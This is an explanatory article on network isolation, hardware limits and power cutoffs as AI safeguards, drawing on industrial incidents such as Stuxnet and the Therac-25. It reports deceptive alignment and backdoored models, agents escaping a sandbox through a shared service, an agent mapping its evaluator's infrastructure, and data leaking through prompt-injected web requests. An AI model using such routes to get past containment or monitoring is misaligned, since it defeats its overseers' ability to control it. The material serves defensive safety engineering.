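# Physical and hardware limits as AI safeguards that do not rely on model behavior

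## What makes a safeguard independent of a model's behavior?

Physical and hardware limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are safeguards that act on what an AI system needs to run: the network that connects it to other computers, the chips that perform its calculations, and the electricity that powers those chips. They are meant to work regardless of what the system has learned to do. Interest in them has grown as developers turn AI models into agents, systems that run code and operate other software with little supervision. An agent that strays from its task can do damage directly, without a person reading its answer and acting on it.

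The more familiar safeguards work through the model's own behavior, which developers shape through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the model's numerical settings to favor answers that score well. This gives the model learned dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways, such as refusing a request for help with a weapon. An instruction to stay within the scope of a task also relies on these dispositions, even though it comes from outside the model, because it works only to the extent that training has disposed the model to follow instructions.

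*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, makes a similar distinction between two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The first is training, which tries to produce a model without goals that would lead it to do so. The second is measures such as access control and monitoring, which treat the model as an untrusted insider and aim to prevent severe harm even if training has failed. Physical limits are only part of this second line. Some monitoring relies on other AI models, or on classifiers that read the first model's internal activity, so it still depends on the monitor's learned behavior.

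The limits fall into four families. Network isolation controls where data can go. Its strictest form is an air gap, in which a system has no network connection to the outside. A milder form is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a model's code runs apart from other systems. A compute cap limits how many calculations a training run, a user or a cluster of chips may perform. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions inside an AI chip or its enclosure that report on or restrict the chip's use, for instance by slowing it once a license expires. The fourth and bluntest option is to cut the electricity.

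### Why trained safeguards can fail together

Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. They use several safeguards, or layers, against the same harm and accept that each will sometimes fail. Safety engineers call this defense in depth. It works well when the layers fail for different reasons and badly when one shared cause can make several fail at once, which is called a common-mode failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety and security glossary uses "common mode" only for components that fail in the same way. It uses "common cause" for the wider class, which includes failures caused by design errors, maintenance errors and natural disasters. Below, "common-mode failure" covers both, because the shared cause is what matters for AI safeguards.

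*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already build models: human feedback, feedback from another AI, and the supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. The paper finds that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other goals. Another is dangerous generalization, in which good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations. The other three are very high or suddenly rising capability, tasks whose results are nearly as hard to judge as to produce, and emergent misalignment, in which a little extra training on one narrow task (writing insecure code, in the original experiment) makes a model misbehave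 across many unrelated subjects.

The comparison rests on argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, though they do cite experiments. In one, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when its input contained a trigger phrase. Human feedback, training on examples of good conduct and training against attacks did not reliably remove this behavior, even when used together.

The comparison also suggests that using a variety of training-side methods helps somewhat. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, was exposed to only two of the seven conditions. But those two, deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization, also threaten the three common methods, so one hidden fault could still defeat all four methods together.

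The IAEA calls an undetected degradation in a safety layer a latent weakness. The term fits failed training well. Testers judge a model's disposition mostly by watching its behavior, so a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it will pass even if its training failed. Every layer that relies on that disposition will then look sound until it is needed.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organization Apollo Research, argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that nobody yet understands well enough how a model's capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control. They prefer to start with what people can set from outside: where they deploy a system, what resources they give it, and what they authorize it to do. They add that malfunctions could still occur even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and that outside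 limits apply to those malfunctions as well.

### Three senses of independence

People who call a safeguard "independent" of a model may mean any of three things, and a limit can have one without the others.

*Independence from cooperation* means that a limit works whether or not the model complies. A computer with no network hardware has this property, but an instruction not to use the internet does not, because it works only if the model follows it.

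*Independence from other layers* means the limit shares no software, credentials or staff with the rest of the stack. For example, if two firewalls have the same administrator password, anyone who has it can open both.

*Independence from influence* means the model cannot change how the limit operates through anything it outputs or any system it can reach. For example, a technician might stand beside a circuit breaker with orders to pull it if the model misbehaves. If the technician learns about misbehavior only from the model's own progress reports, the model can still influence whether the breaker is used, even though the breaker is physical.

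In nuclear safety, the IAEA's definition of independent equipment covers two of these kinds of independence. The equipment must be able to do its job whether other equipment operates or fails, and despite the effects of the event it exists to handle. The first condition is close to independence from other layers. The second matches independence from influence, because for an AI safeguard the event is a capable model acting outside its task, and the effects include whatever the model does to the safeguard. The definition doesn't cover independence from cooperation, presumably because a reactor can't choose whether to cooperate.

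Safeguards often have only the first property. A second AI model that watches the first needs no cooperation from it, but the two may share blind spots if a developer trained them in the same way. Dung and Mai also list collusion between AI systems among their seven conditions. Software isolation can have the same defect. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of a sandbox through a shared internal service, and the company afterwards called for "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls in its technical report. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more resources or permissions, which would defeat independence from influence without any flaw in the software.

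### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that two layers, A and B, guard against the same harm and that each fails once in 100 attempts. The chance that both fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose safeguards A and B each fail once in 100 attempts, and harm gets through only when both fail. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1/100 × 1/100 of attempts, or once in 10,000. If B fails in half the cases in which A does, both fail in 1/100 × 1/2 of attempts, or once in 200, so the harm gets through fifty times as often.

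Testing A and B separately would not reveal the difference, because each would show a failure rate of one in 100 in both cases. A team can tell the cases apart only by testing both layers together, and if the failures are unrelated, it would need about 10,000 attempts to expect a single joint failure.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme version. If ten layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion attempts. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as a single layer that fails once in 100.

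By the same arithmetic, a crude limit can be worth adding behind layer A, which fails once in 100 attempts. If the second layer also fails once in 100 attempts, but does so in half of A's failures, both fail together once in 200 attempts. If it instead fails one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to A, both fail together once in 1,000. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that research effort should often go to techniques that fail differently from the rest, even if they fail more often.

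All these figures describe single attempts, but an agent can make many. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 attempts. With a 1 in 200 chance, it reaches the same odds after 200 attempts. An agent that learns from its failures would do better.

### The case for physical limits, and the doubt

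The best argument for a physical limit is that it does not depend on persuasion or good intentions. A cut cable carries no data, however capable the model is. Engineers can also test such a limit without assessing what the model has learned. They can look for connections across an air gap, or try to send data the wrong way through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. The results do not change if the model can tell that it is being tested.

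The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. An interlock makes a dangerous state impossible unless a physical condition is met. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer moved much of this protection into software and chose not to duplicate all of the old hardware. After the accidents, related software faults were also found in the Therac-20, but its interlocks had prevented them from injuring anyone.

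The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors and put the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. The machine's eventual redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors.

It is hard to find a clearer case of similar faults meeting a physical limit in one machine and mostly software in another. But the comparison is not controlled, since the two machines differed in other ways, and the faulty code did not search for a way around the interlocks, as an agent might. The interlocks also hid the software faults for years, so nobody corrected them before the manufacturer removed hardware.

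A physical device may not be fully independent, because people design it, install it, hold the key and decide when it may be bypassed, and software usually relays the commands. Dung and Mai observe that every safety technique passes through fallible bottlenecks, including physical devices that can malfunction and the people who write safety code. Industrial plants have found that staff and contractors bridge air gaps in the course of ordinary work. The IAEA notes that a fault in a backup system may go unnoticed until the system is needed in a test or an emergency. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the system will work a year later.

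A chip stops without current, but shutting down an AI system this way requires people to detect the problem, decide to act and cut off every source of power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the hardware. Even without grid power, on-site backups might keep it running, as they did for data centers in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

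Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, expects no single switch to solve the problem, partly because AI systems can run on computers outside American jurisdiction, but she sees room for emergency overrides at "different layers", according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. A safeguard sold as hardware can still depend on a model's behavior. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* counts Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, as hardware-level protection and says it aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. This kind of quarantine requires recognizing the agent's behavior first, so its independence from influence depends on what the monitor reads and whether an agent can shape it.

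Exceptions may be the hardest part of the doubt to answer, because people make them to get more use out of the system. An agent with no network cannot fetch the software it needs, and a chip under a tight cap does less work. Dung and Mai call such losses a safety tax, and they count unwillingness to accept it as a way for a safeguard to fail. Their example is a rule that developers should build only AI systems at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule because more advanced systems offer such large benefits.

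## What do industrial plants show about air gaps and hardwired limits?

Industrial plants have made such exceptions for decades. A refinery, steelworks or power station depends on an industrial control system, a network of instruments and computers that keeps a physical process within set limits. Sensors send temperature, pressure or speed readings to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer. The controller compares each reading with a value chosen by an engineer, then opens a valve or slows a motor to correct any difference. Operators monitor the process on control room screens and can step in by hand. The industry calls this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office information technology.

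For a long time, plant owners saw little reason to defend their control systems against hackers. In *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1*, an article for the industry alliance ISAGCA, Sanjay Chhillar of Siemens recalls that engineers built these systems for safety, reliability and availability, and that they were protected mainly by gates and locks. Few outsiders knew the equipment's specialized protocols, and many control networks had no connection outside the plant. There were no reports of cyberattacks on such systems until about 2010, though Chhillar suspects that plants lacked the tools to investigate any that occurred.

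Many industrial controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, so anyone who gets onto the control network can often run the plant. Plants therefore had to rely mainly on isolation for protection.

### Three plants and the paths into them

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. These fast-spinning cylinders separate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or weapons. Researchers and journalists widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

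The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm came in on removable media. According to an opinion article in *Dark Reading*, a security publication, it moved between sites on USB sticks and then spread across networks for months through software flaws that nobody had yet patched. The article puts the damage at 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges. The worm had a way in because people still have to carry files into an isolated plant. Chhillar lists configuration files, software patches and material from contractors among the things that must cross an air gap.

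Stuxnet also kept normal values on the control room's screens while it changed how the machines ran. One version recorded ordinary sensor readings and played them back, and it targeted the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The operators who might have noticed the sabotage and the automatic system that should have limited it relied on the same compromised computers. This common-mode failure made the screens useless as a second layer of protection.

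On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant was not a deliberate target. Slammer sent copies of itself to random internet addresses and infected machines there that ran an unpatched Microsoft database program. OODA Loop (2003), a security news service, reported that the plant's staff believed a firewall protected their network. A firewall blocks or admits network traffic according to rules, and the one at the edge of the owner's corporate network did block the kind of traffic that Slammer used.

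The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) traced the infection to a consultant who supplied software that ran on one of the company's servers. The consultant had a dedicated line that entered the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server, then spread over that line to the corporate network and from there to the plant network. There it produced so much traffic that computers could no longer communicate with each other. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the display that summarizes the plant's safety readings, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

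The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the plant's control and protection functions kept working. The reactor had also already been shut down for almost a year. CBS News reported that operators use the two affected systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but that neither formally counts as safety equipment. The safety display also had an analog backup, which the worm did not affect.

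Routine software support had created this path. In February 2002, eleven months before the infection, the NRC had sent plant owners a security order about outside connections that bypass network protections. The company's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the infection. Afterwards, the company began documenting every external connection and installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

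In December 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) disclosed an attack on a steelworks in its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). According to the English translation in Waterfall Security's *Hackers Seriously Damage German Steel Mill* (2014), the attackers used targeted, deceptive emails to get into the office network and then the production networks. Control components and entire installations failed more and more often. A blast furnace then had an uncontrolled shutdown, which caused massive damage.

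Here the path into the process network came from ordinary business needs. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014) explains that companies built many process networks to be isolated and connected them later for ordering, scheduling, remote support and a better view of production. IET's *Hack targets industrial plant causing massive damage* adds that companies also use statistics and logs from these networks to improve a process.

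The BSI is the only original source on the steelworks incident, and it did not name the company or explain how the attackers crossed from the office to the plant. Lee and colleagues rate the account as "probably true" and give its technical detail two points out of five. They believe that the attackers intended the damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) instead attributes the damage to spying software that scanned the network and probably overwhelmed old control equipment with traffic. It identifies the site as a Thyssenkrupp furnace in Duisburg and puts the cost at $4 million in repairs and $6 million in lost revenue. The cost figures depend on that identification, which the laboratory inferred from secondary reports and the timing of a shutdown that the company had announced for repairs and upgrades.

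If the laboratory is right about the scanning, the damage to the furnace was unintentional, like the loss of the displays at Davis-Besse. A boundary around a control network has to block stray traffic as well as deliberate attacks.

### How isolated are plants in practice?

Of these three plants, only Natanz is known to have had an air gap. Davis-Besse and the steelworks had linked their plant networks to their office networks, so their cases show what can happen without an air gap but provide little evidence of how well one works.

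The best-known evidence that such links are normal comes from Sean McGurk, who directed a national cybersecurity center at the US Department of Homeland Security. He told a congressional hearing on May 25, 2011, that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found an operations network separate from the company's business network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in some extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

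People in the industry still repeat these numbers, often without saying where they came from. McGurk gave them in a spoken answer to a question about threats, and he didn't break them down by industry or define a direct connection. He did not explain how the department had chosen the companies, so they may not represent plants in general. He also did not say whether any of them ran nuclear reactors. An average of 11 could mean that many plants had a handful of connections and a few had hundreds.

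The count also includes very different kinds of links. FedScoop later quoted McGurk as saying that some connections were as innocuous as a shared printer, which companies had set up to save time and money. The finding that no assessed network was separate is stronger evidence than the average because it does not depend on how anyone counted connections. That finding is fifteen years old, but the business reasons for connecting plants have not weakened since.

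Eric Byres, a controls engineer who worked for a maker of industrial firewalls, concluded that the air gap is a myth. He argued that plants need information from outside, such as a consultant's new controller logic to fix a fault, an urgent software patch, or a better product recipe from the laboratory. If no cable can bring these in, someone will carry them in on a USB stick or laptop. Those routes can carry malicious software just as easily as a cable can, and they are harder to manage because no single device monitors everything that passes. Byres thinks that believing in the gap is itself harmful, since a team that trusts it has less reason to look for what crosses it.

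By the time Byres wrote about the debate, few specialists still defended air gaps. In *SCADA Security*, he describes looking online for security bloggers who favored them and finding none. He had quoted Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro as a supporter because of a 2008 post against ever connecting critical control systems to the internet in any way. Ferguson wrote back that he had changed his mind after spending time with equipment makers and plant operators. In a later white paper, Ferguson called physically separating networks infeasible in practice. Lee and colleagues take much the same position, because files often cross a gap even when no network connects the two sides.

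A reader of Byres's article concluded that the controllers in an old control system he knew had never had an air gap. The system ran on two Windows machines that had no connection to any other network and no working USB support, and staff used only new, blank discs for backups. But he remembered a serial cable that bypassed the two machines and ran straight to the controllers to collect operating data for the site's records. For convenience, the company had connected the cable's other end to the corporate network.

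The case for isolation is strongest in nuclear plants. NRC regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication, according to a second OODA Loop (2003) report on Davis-Besse. The Slammer worm spread through the corporate and plant networks at Davis-Besse, but the control and protection functions still worked. Even Byres concedes that reactor control systems may be truly isolated. However, Slammer was a weak test of isolation because it attacked only one kind of database software and did not target the reactor's protection system.

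Other defenders make a more modest claim. One of Byres's readers compares isolation to a single arrow in a quiver, useful in the right setting but never meant to work alone. Chhillar calls the air gap a myth in his title, but he also describes air gaps as "very effective barriers" if operators implement them correctly and maintain them. He doubts that a modern company can do so.

Part of this dispute is about what "air gap" means. When Byres asks for an example of a real one, he means a gap that no electronic information ever crosses, whether by cable, USB stick or laptop. Almost no working plant could meet that standard. Defenders usually mean that there is no network link and that people control which files go in. Chhillar warns that the term is used even more loosely when a company considers its control network air-gapped because a firewall separates it from the office. A regulator or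 engineer therefore learns very little from the claim that a system is "air-gapped" until someone lists what crosses the boundary and how.

An air gap in the defenders' sense makes an attack harder even when files get through. Intruders with a live connection, like those at the steelworks, can look around, try something and adjust. A program that arrives on a USB stick needs its instructions in advance, because nobody outside can see what it finds or send it new ones until someone carries more data across. Stuxnet's makers overcame this, but probably only with a state's resources and detailed knowledge of the target. The lack of a network connection would have stopped most attackers and any worm that spreads at random.

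### Zones, conduits and one-way links

Plants that allow some connections need to limit them and keep track of them. The main international standards for industrial control security, ISA/IEC 62443, use zones and conduits for this. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, such as the controllers of one furnace. A conduit is a set of communication channels between two zones. An engineering team first draws a boundary around the system and estimates what an attack could do to it. The team then divides the equipment into zones, identifies every conduit and decides how much protection each zone and conduit needs. The standards describe four levels of protection, from one that stops accidental misuse to one that should withstand skilled attackers with ample resources.

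Under this scheme, the consultant's line at Davis-Besse would count as a conduit, and the company would have had to record it and protect it like the others. Zones also suit equipment that is hard to secure from within. McGurk told the 2011 hearing that many control systems were 10 to 30 years old and could not take new security software, so their owners had to enclose them in a protected area or find another way to reduce the risk. Lee and colleagues give similar advice about conduits, recommending that companies document, limit and monitor the access points because traffic is easier to watch when it has to pass through a few chokepoints.

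The weakness is that most conduits depend on firewalls, which are computers running software under somebody's administrator account. The *Dark Reading* article describes an industrial firm whose control network had just passed an internal security audit with no known vulnerabilities. The firm then hired a tester and gave her control of one ordinary office computer. Five minutes later she could operate equipment in the plant. The office and the plant shared one system of administrator accounts, so a credential left on the office computer also gave her access through the firewall. The story is an anecdote from an unnamed architect at the unnamed firm, but it shows why a zone boundary gives little independence when the same accounts control both sides.

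A data diode removes this problem in one direction by omitting the hardware needed to send data that way. In a common design, an optical fiber joins a box on the plant's side to a box on the office's side. The plant's box has a light source but no detector, and the office's box has a detector but no light source. Data leaves the plant as pulses of light, and nothing on the office side can send a pulse back, whatever software runs there and whoever holds the passwords.

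Most network software, however, normally waits for the receiver to confirm what arrived and resends anything lost. Diode systems get around this with a computer on each side. The one in the plant collects data from the control system, returns the confirmations that the control system requires, and transmits a copy through the fiber. The one in the office uses the copy to build a replica of the plant's server, which office staff can query without any message reaching the plant. Because the office computer cannot request lost data, the plant computer has to repeat data or add enough redundancy for the office computer to repair errors.

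Another of Byres's readers had used diodes on a project whose founders had ruled out any connection between the business network and the plant, without considering that the business would need plant data. The diodes supplied that data and kept the rule more or less intact, because data could flow only from the plant to the business.

A diode that only lets data out of a plant blocks commands from outside but doesn't stop secrets from leaving. Reversing it keeps secrets in but allows malicious files to enter. Plant operators mostly worry about what gets in, while people designing a network to contain an AI system have to worry at least as much about what gets out. A plant with an outward-pointing diode still needs patches and new controller logic, which have to arrive by some other path, often the same USB stick or laptop that Byres warns about.

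Official guidance now relies more on controlled connections than on complete separation. The *Dark Reading* article reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, forbids using firewalls to connect certain classes of control network to a less trusted corporate network, and forbids remote control of critical networks from less trusted ones. The article recommends one-way gateways for such links and says this is not a return to air gaps. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its guide to operational technology security, which recommends dividing networks into segments with controlled boundaries and describes one-way gateways as one way to enforce them. Joint guidance that Australia, the United States and several allies published in 2024 also advises operators to separate operational technology from all other networks.

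### Interlocks and the Therac-25

Diodes and zones restrict what can reach a controller, while an interlock limits what the machine can do when the controller is wrong, whether because of an intruder or a programming error. The Therac-25 is a detailed example of what an interlock has to prevent.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target, and a filter then evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed roughly 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The machine was dangerous if it produced the stronger current without the target and filter in place. The Therac-20 had interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

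Leveson and Turner describe two separate programming errors that let the dangerous state occur. In Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, an operator twice selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time, which left some parts of the machine ready for X-rays and others for electrons. Both patients died of their overdoses.

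A software counter that overflowed led to an accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the program kept adding one to the counter, and any value other than zero meant that the program still had to check the turntable's position. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

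Either error would have been hard to find by ordinary testing, because a tester would have had to type a correction within eight seconds or press a button on one pass out of 256. With a hardware interlock on the turntable, a switch stays open and the strong beam has no power if the target and filter are out of place, regardless of which line of code is at fault. Engineers do not accept a single hardware part whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and *The Therac-25 Incidents* argues that the same rule should apply to software. The hardware safeguards in the eventual redesign included an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

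Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software. This makes explanations of why the errors arose less certain, but it does not much affect the comparison with the Therac-20, which contained the Tyler error.

A limit enforced by physics and one enforced by code may look the same from a control room, but the physical one is harder to defeat remotely. To keep a steam turbine from exceeding a certain speed, an engineer can enter the maximum into a controller, which closes the steam valve whenever a sensor measures a higher speed. Many steam turbines have also had a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft. As the shaft turns faster, the bolt pushes outward against its spring, and at the set speed it strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. Both methods stop the turbine in a routine test,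 but someone can defeat the controller just by changing a number or falsifying the sensor's reading, possibly from another country, while defeating the bolt requires going to the turbine with tools.

A limit with fewer possible states is also easier to check. An inspector can spin the turbine to see whether the bolt trips at the right speed, and the result holds as long as nobody alters the bolt and it does not corrode or stick. The controller's program may pass the same test and still fail on a rare combination of inputs, as the software in Yakima did.

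Many modern protective devices look like hardware but run on code. McGurk told the 2011 hearing about his department's 2007 Aurora experiment, which showed that attackers could use digital protective circuits to destroy large rotating machines. In 2017 attackers got into the programmable safety controllers meant to shut down the process at a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Three decades after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson worried about the same trend in *The Therac-25*, observing that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may still catch a fault in the main system, but an intruder or a shared programming error could disable both.

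Plants can also fail to diagnose the faults that a good interlock reveals. At a radiation therapy center in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. The students entered and edited treatment settings in ways that experienced operators did not, which triggered a software error, and the hardware blocked its effects. Leveson and Turner report that this had gone on since the center acquired the machine. Nobody there connected the trips with a software error until a physicist heard about the Therac-25 accidents and began to experiment.

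## Which kinds of network isolation surround AI systems, and what does each leave open?

A plant's owner uses isolation to keep other people's programs away from the controllers. A company that trains or tests AI agents wants them to write and run programs, so its isolation has to contain unfamiliar code that is already inside.

The model often runs outside that boundary. It only produces text, and a separate program, often called a harness, finds the commands in that text, runs them in a sandbox and adds the results to what the model reads next. For example, Inspect, the testing software built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. Code that escapes such a sandbox does not take the model with it, because the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are on other machines. Protecting the weights takes different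 controls. The link to the harness is also a possible way out of the sandbox, and AISI warns that future agents might use it to try to reach Inspect's code.

Six methods of isolation, from weakest to strongest, differ in what enforces them and in how much work they prevent:

| Method | What enforces it | What the model's code can still reach | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Software on the same computer | The host's operating system, and any network the operator attaches | Very little |
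| Virtual machine | Software on the same computer, with support from the processor | The software that runs the virtual machine, and any attached network | Tasks that need the host's own files or devices |
| Allowlist of destinations | Software on the same computer or on a separate server | Every listed service, and whatever that service can reach | Open-ended web research |
| Firewall at the cluster's edge | Software on separate equipment | Other machines in the cluster, and approved destinations | Direct contact with anything unapproved |
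| One-way transfer into the cluster | Hardware | Everything inside, including files that arrive | Any exchange that needs a request or a reply |
| Full air gap | The absence of connecting hardware | Everything inside, and any disks that people carry | Live web access, remote work, use of a model hosted elsewhere |

### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system limits to some of the computer's files and connections. Containers start quickly, so a company can create a new one for every attempt at a task. But all the containers on a computer normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and network traffic. A flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take control of the whole machine.

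Anthropic reduces this risk for the code that its chat product, claude.ai, writes and runs. It uses gVisor, software that places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. Each session gets a temporary set of files, and no code runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude therefore cannot use the files on that computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

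A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among several virtual machines. NVIDIA recommends this separation for agents that run code. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or its supporting software to reach the host. That software usually offers less to attack than a full kernel does, but it runs on the same physical computer as the code it confines.

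Containers and virtual machines confine code to part of a computer, but they don't necessarily restrict where data can go over a network. A virtual machine with full internet access is still working as designed, so companies need separate network controls.

An agent can also learn a lot without leaving its sandbox. When AISI prompted one to find out what it could about its surroundings, it inferred an employee's full name, identified the cloud provider and hardware, and worked out how AISI routed requests through an internal server. One request returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, from which the agent reconstructed a history of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. An agent could use such details to look for weaknesses in the next boundary.

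### Allowlists and firewalls

An allowlist names the destinations that code may contact and blocks all others. Often a proxy server enforces the list by checking each request and forwarding only those to listed destinations. NVIDIA recommends blocking outbound connections by default because they can carry data out or give an outsider a direct connection to the machine. The proxy should run on a different computer from the agent's code, because code that took over a shared computer could change the list.

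In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, technology consultant Heaton (2026) points out that an agent with read-only permission can still leak information. Requesting a web page also sends data, and malicious text on one page can instruct an agent to include private information in its next request. Heaton says that an allowlist closes this route, but it does so only if nobody can use a listed service to pass the information on. A site where anyone can post files would therefore be a poor choice for the list, even if its contents are useful.

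Listed services may also have connections of their own. If a service can fetch files from the internet and an agent's code can control what it fetches, the agent has indirect internet access, even if the list contains only one internal address. An engineer therefore has to examine both the list and what each service on it can reach.

A firewall at the edge of a cluster, a group of linked computers, adds a boundary on separate equipment, so code that has taken over its host cannot change the firewall's rules unless it finds a flaw in the firewall or obtains an administrator's credentials. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a seven-layer design with this firewall as the outermost layer and a dedicated virtual machine inside it. The firewall allows only necessary traffic, such as requests to the service that runs the model. Riskier work also gets its own cloud account with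 separate access controls.

CrowdStrike, a security company, says that an agent would have no general route to the internet or to neighboring systems even if every inner layer of protection failed. Whether this is true depends on where the network boundary is. A firewall around a large cluster does not stop code from moving between machines inside it, so a company that runs risky tests beside ordinary research also needs boundaries within the cluster.

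### One-way links and air gaps

A data diode around an AI cluster would usually point inward, letting software and data enter but nothing leave through that link. Code inside could not request a missing package, because the request would have to leave the cluster. Someone outside would have to predict what each task needed and send it in advance.

Staff could read the results inside the building, or the company could send them out through a second diode that points outward. But if software passed data along both diodes automatically, the pair would form an ordinary two-way connection, and only the checks on outgoing data would limit what left. An outward diode is better suited to sending logs to a monitoring room with no other connections. The agent's code could not reach the computers there, although it could still influence what the logs contained.

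A full air gap requires the model, its accelerators and every tool to be inside the boundary. People still carry files across on disks. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have also made isolated computers leak data through radio emissions, fan noise and heat. These channels are generally slow and need a receiver nearby, so they are a greater risk to passwords than to a model's weights.

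An air gap also prevents testing over a network, which is the only way many developers let customers and outside evaluators use their best models. Such a model can be tested behind an air gap only if the developer gives the evaluator a copy of the weights or runs the tests at the developer's own site.

### The NCSC's guidance on agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency is preparing formal guidance to replace that advice.

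The NCSC advises organizations to run every agent in a sandbox, and it grades network access on four levels. As Heaton lists them, level 1 is unrestricted internet access, and level 2 limits access to an allowlist. At level 3, the agent can reach only the service that runs its model. Level 4 allows no outside connection and puts the model inside the sandbox. The recommended starting point is to deny all connections and then permit only those the task requires.

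Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a second scale for the computer on which the agent runs, from no separation between the agent and other work to dedicated hardware. Two scales are more informative than one because an agent might have its own computer and unrestricted internet access, or share a computer but have no network access. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust choice.

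The NCSC warns that people can bypass safeguards built into a model, and that an agent on a long task may lose important instructions when software compresses the record of its earlier work. Organizations may need to repeat those instructions, but the agency tells them not to "rely on prompting alone". It also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration, because an agent may find mistakes or software flaws in them. Infosecurity Magazine adds that organizations should, where possible, separate the agent's code from its supporting services and from the service that runs the model.

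Credentials can extend an agent's reach beyond the sandbox. The NCSC therefore wants each agent to have its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs, and passwords or keys that expire quickly. A proxy can add a key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent's code never holds the key. This makes the key harder to steal. But the code can still misuse it by sending a harmful request through the proxy, so the key's permissions matter more than where the company keeps it.

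The amount of human oversight depends on what could go wrong. People may approve each action beforehand, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to work alone. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends that named people be responsible for the agent and monitor it in real time. Turner reports that organizations might run experiments during office hours, when more staff can watch, before allowing work at night or on weekends.

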